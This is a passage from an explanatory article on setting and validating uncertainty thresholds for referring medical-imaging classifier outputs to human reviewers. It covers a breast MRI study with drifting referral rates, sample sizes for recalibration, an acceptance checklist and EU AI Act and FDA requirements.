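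Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the classifier has a 55% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 60% chance. On the second, the classifier has a 70% chance and the reviewer 95%. An uncertainty threshold would refer the first case, which raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, although referring the second would raise it by 25.

In simulated fraud detection with nine artificial analysts, this approach lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The analysts' skills were synthetic, so a hospital can't assume a similar gain. Alves and colleagues also object to training the classifier and the referral rule together, as many earlier systems do, because the classifier can end up poorly trained on the cases that would be referred. If half the clinic's reviewers are ill, the classifier has to answer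 some of those cases anyway, and it may do so very badly.

### A 20% target that drifted

A breast MRI study from October 2026 shows how far a planned workload can be from the real one. Alalwany and Alsharif (2026), in *AdaSwitch3D*, trained networks to outline tumours on scans from three sources and adapted them to a fourth using only five labelled scans. Two adapted networks outlined each tumour, and a small model called a router chose between them. The uncertainty score was

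0.7 · (1 − router's confidence) + 0.3 · (1 − agreement between the two outlines)

In one experiment, the uncertainty threshold τ was set to refer 20% of 40 validation scans, then tested on 80 others. The process was repeated five times with different random splits. The referral rate on the test scans averaged 35% and ranged from 23.75% to 56.25%. In a clinic with 1,000 cases a day, that range would mean about 240 to 560 referrals a day.

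With only 40 validation scans, chance alone could easily move the rate by ten percentage points or more, but it does not explain why all five rates were above 20%. One possible reason is that the researchers developed the router on those same scans, so it may have been more confident about them than about new ones.

Alalwany and Alsharif counted an outline as poor if its Dice score was below 0.20. Over the five runs, the system accepted 90 of 167 poor outlines. In the worst run, it referred 19 of the 80 scans and caught 5 of 23 poor outlines, about as many as a random choice of 19 scans would have. They also tried other targets on the validation scans. The table gives averages over the five runs.

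| Target on the validation scans | Test scans reviewed | Poor outlines caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refer 10% of scans | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Refer 30% of scans | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| Refer 50% of scans | 56.8% | 62.9% |
| Catch 70% of poor outlines | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Catch 90% of poor outlines | 96.0% | 96.9% |

If scans were referred at random, the share of poor outlines caught would equal the share of scans reviewed. The score was therefore at best slightly better than chance, and it was no better than chance when the target was to catch 70% of poor outlines.

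This seems to be because both networks often made the same mistake. The poor outlines that the system accepted had a median agreement of 0.84 and a median router confidence of 0.85. A scan with those values scores about 0.15, which is below the τ of 0.34 in one of the runs. In 20 of the 90 cases, neither network drew any tumour.

The researchers present this as a negative result. Their networks were weak, with an average Dice score of about 0.38, so a better system might produce a more useful uncertainty score. Still, nobody could have detected the problem by checking the 20% target, because the validation scans met it by design.

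### Resetting τ at a new site

A clinic should recalibrate when it buys a different type of scanner, changes the image-processing software, retrains the network or starts serving a different group of patients. It should not recalibrate to compensate for a faulty scanner, because raising τ until a dirty lens produces 20% referrals again would only hide the fault.

The number of cases depends on what the clinic wants to know. These are approximate figures for the example clinic, at 95% confidence.

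| Question | Cases needed | Diagnoses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Will the referral rate be within 5 percentage points of 20%? | 250 recent cases | No |
| Does the score rank errors better than chance? | 200 cases, including about 20 errors | Yes |
| Is the selective risk within 1.5 percentage points of 3.75%? | 620 answered cases | Yes |
| Does the classifier silently miss less than 2% of disease? | 150 patients with the disease, none missed | Yes |

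The first question takes less than a day to answer for a scanner that supplies 300 cases. For the second, 200 labelled cases would estimate an AUROC of 0.85 to within about 0.11, which is imprecise but clearly above 0.5. At 50 spare reviews a day, collecting them takes four days. The last question needs the most labelled cases. If one patient in ten has the disease, finding 150 patients with it takes about 1,500 labelled cases, and a single miss raises the number of such patients needed to about 240.

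Alalwany and Alsharif had ten validation scans per centre and decided that this was too few to set a separate threshold for each centre. With ten scans, the threshold for a 20% target depends on which two have the highest scores.

The labelled cases have to be a random sample of everything the classifier reads. Diagnoses from ordinary referrals require no extra work, but they cover only cases above τ, so they don't reveal the silent errors below it.

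Some clinics might prefer to skip τ and refer the most uncertain 20% of cases from each device every day. This keeps the workload steady, and if a new camera changes every score without changing their order, the clinic still refers the right cases without any adjustment. If the order is wrong, the clinic reviews the wrong 20%, as with the RETFound classifier that did worse than chance at a new source. A fixed percentage also makes the referral alarm useless because the referral rate can no longer change, so the clinic has to watch the score at which each day's top 20% begins. A scanner that has started producing poor images may need far more than 20% of its cases reviewed.

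Uncertainty scores sometimes still rank errors well on data from a new source. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs and measured uncertainty by how much flipping or rotating the image changed the outline. On two other collections, the average Dice score fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels stayed above 0.83, compared with 0.88 on the original collection. These AUROC figures compare pixels, so they don't show whether the uncertainty score would pick out the right patients for review.

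If the ranking fails at a new site, the clinic needs a different score or a network trained on local images. Reviewing all 300 of the scanner's cases would be safe, but the 140 referrals from other machines would bring the total to 440 reviews a day.

### An acceptance checklist

The table lists a test for each noise assumption that a clinic can run before it switches the threshold on. The limits are examples for the clinic above, which allows at most 40 silent errors in 1,000 cases, equivalent to a selective risk of 5% at 80% coverage. Other services should set their own limits based on the harm an error would cause.

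| Assumption | Test | Number to report | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation raises uncertainty | Damage labelled images in steps until they are black, keeping τ fixed | Silent errors as a share of all cases at each step | The share exceeds 4% on images that pass the quality check, or a black image gets an automatic diagnosis |
| Errors stay ranked as more uncertain than correct answers | Score damaged images and 200 labelled cases from each new site | AUROC with its margin of error, and the share of errors referred | The margin includes 0.5, or a random referral of the same size would catch as many errors |
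| Deployed inputs resemble the calibration inputs | Run 250 recent cases from each device, then label a random sample of the answered ones | Referral rate and selective risk for each device | No value of τ keeps referrals within 250 a day and selective risk within 5% |
| The perturbation is of known type and size | Reproduce every fault in the maintenance records, and make each one worse than recorded | The mildest severity at which silent errors exceed 4% | Images at that severity pass the quality check |
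| The perturbation does not depend on whether the prediction is right | Attack the score in both directions without changing the diagnosis, and compare image quality between errors and correct answers | Possible silent errors and needless referrals at a stated ε | Possible silent errors exceed 4% and someone has both a motive and access to the files, or real faults lower the scores of errors more than those of correct answers |

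In triage, every row also needs a separate limit for missed disease. Sample size matters too, because an observed rate of 3.9% in 100 or 200 cases does not establish that the true rate is below 4%.

Few ordinary networks would pass the attack test at several grey levels, so the clinic first has to decide whether an attack is plausible. If it is, storing a hash of each image when the camera creates it may be cheaper than retraining the network.

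The results apply to one version of the network, one τ and one way of preparing the images. Changing any of these means repeating the tests.

### Requirements in the EU and the United States

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, they also need protection against adversarial examples. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the Act sets no acceptable rate for silent errors. Systems that continue learning in use must also limit feedback loops. Such loops could affect a referral rule that learns only from the cases it refers.

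The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a system to be designed so that its overseers can monitor it, notice anomalies, override its answers and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The alarms and blind reviews described above would help with these duties, but the article does not set the number of reviewers a service needs.

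These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The amendments that postponed them, described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also exempt some functions that only assist users, if a failure poses no risk to health. A triage classifier is unlikely to qualify because it can miss disease.

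Team-NB, an association of the organisations that assess medical devices in Europe, says the Act's requirements will still apply directly to these devices. That could change under a December 2025 Commission proposal, which the law firm Taylor Wessing says would make the device regulations the main framework.

The main US document on the subject, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It contains non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA had made finishing the draft a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

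A classifier that reads medical images still counts as a device under American rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the exemption for decision-support software excludes anything that analyses such images. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on that exemption dropped a discussion of automation bias, but this mainly affects software that uses other kinds of data.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), may be the most useful American document for a clinic that expects to reset τ. Such a plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application and make them later without a new one. The plan could specify who may change τ at a new site, how many labelled cases they need and which results would rule out the change.
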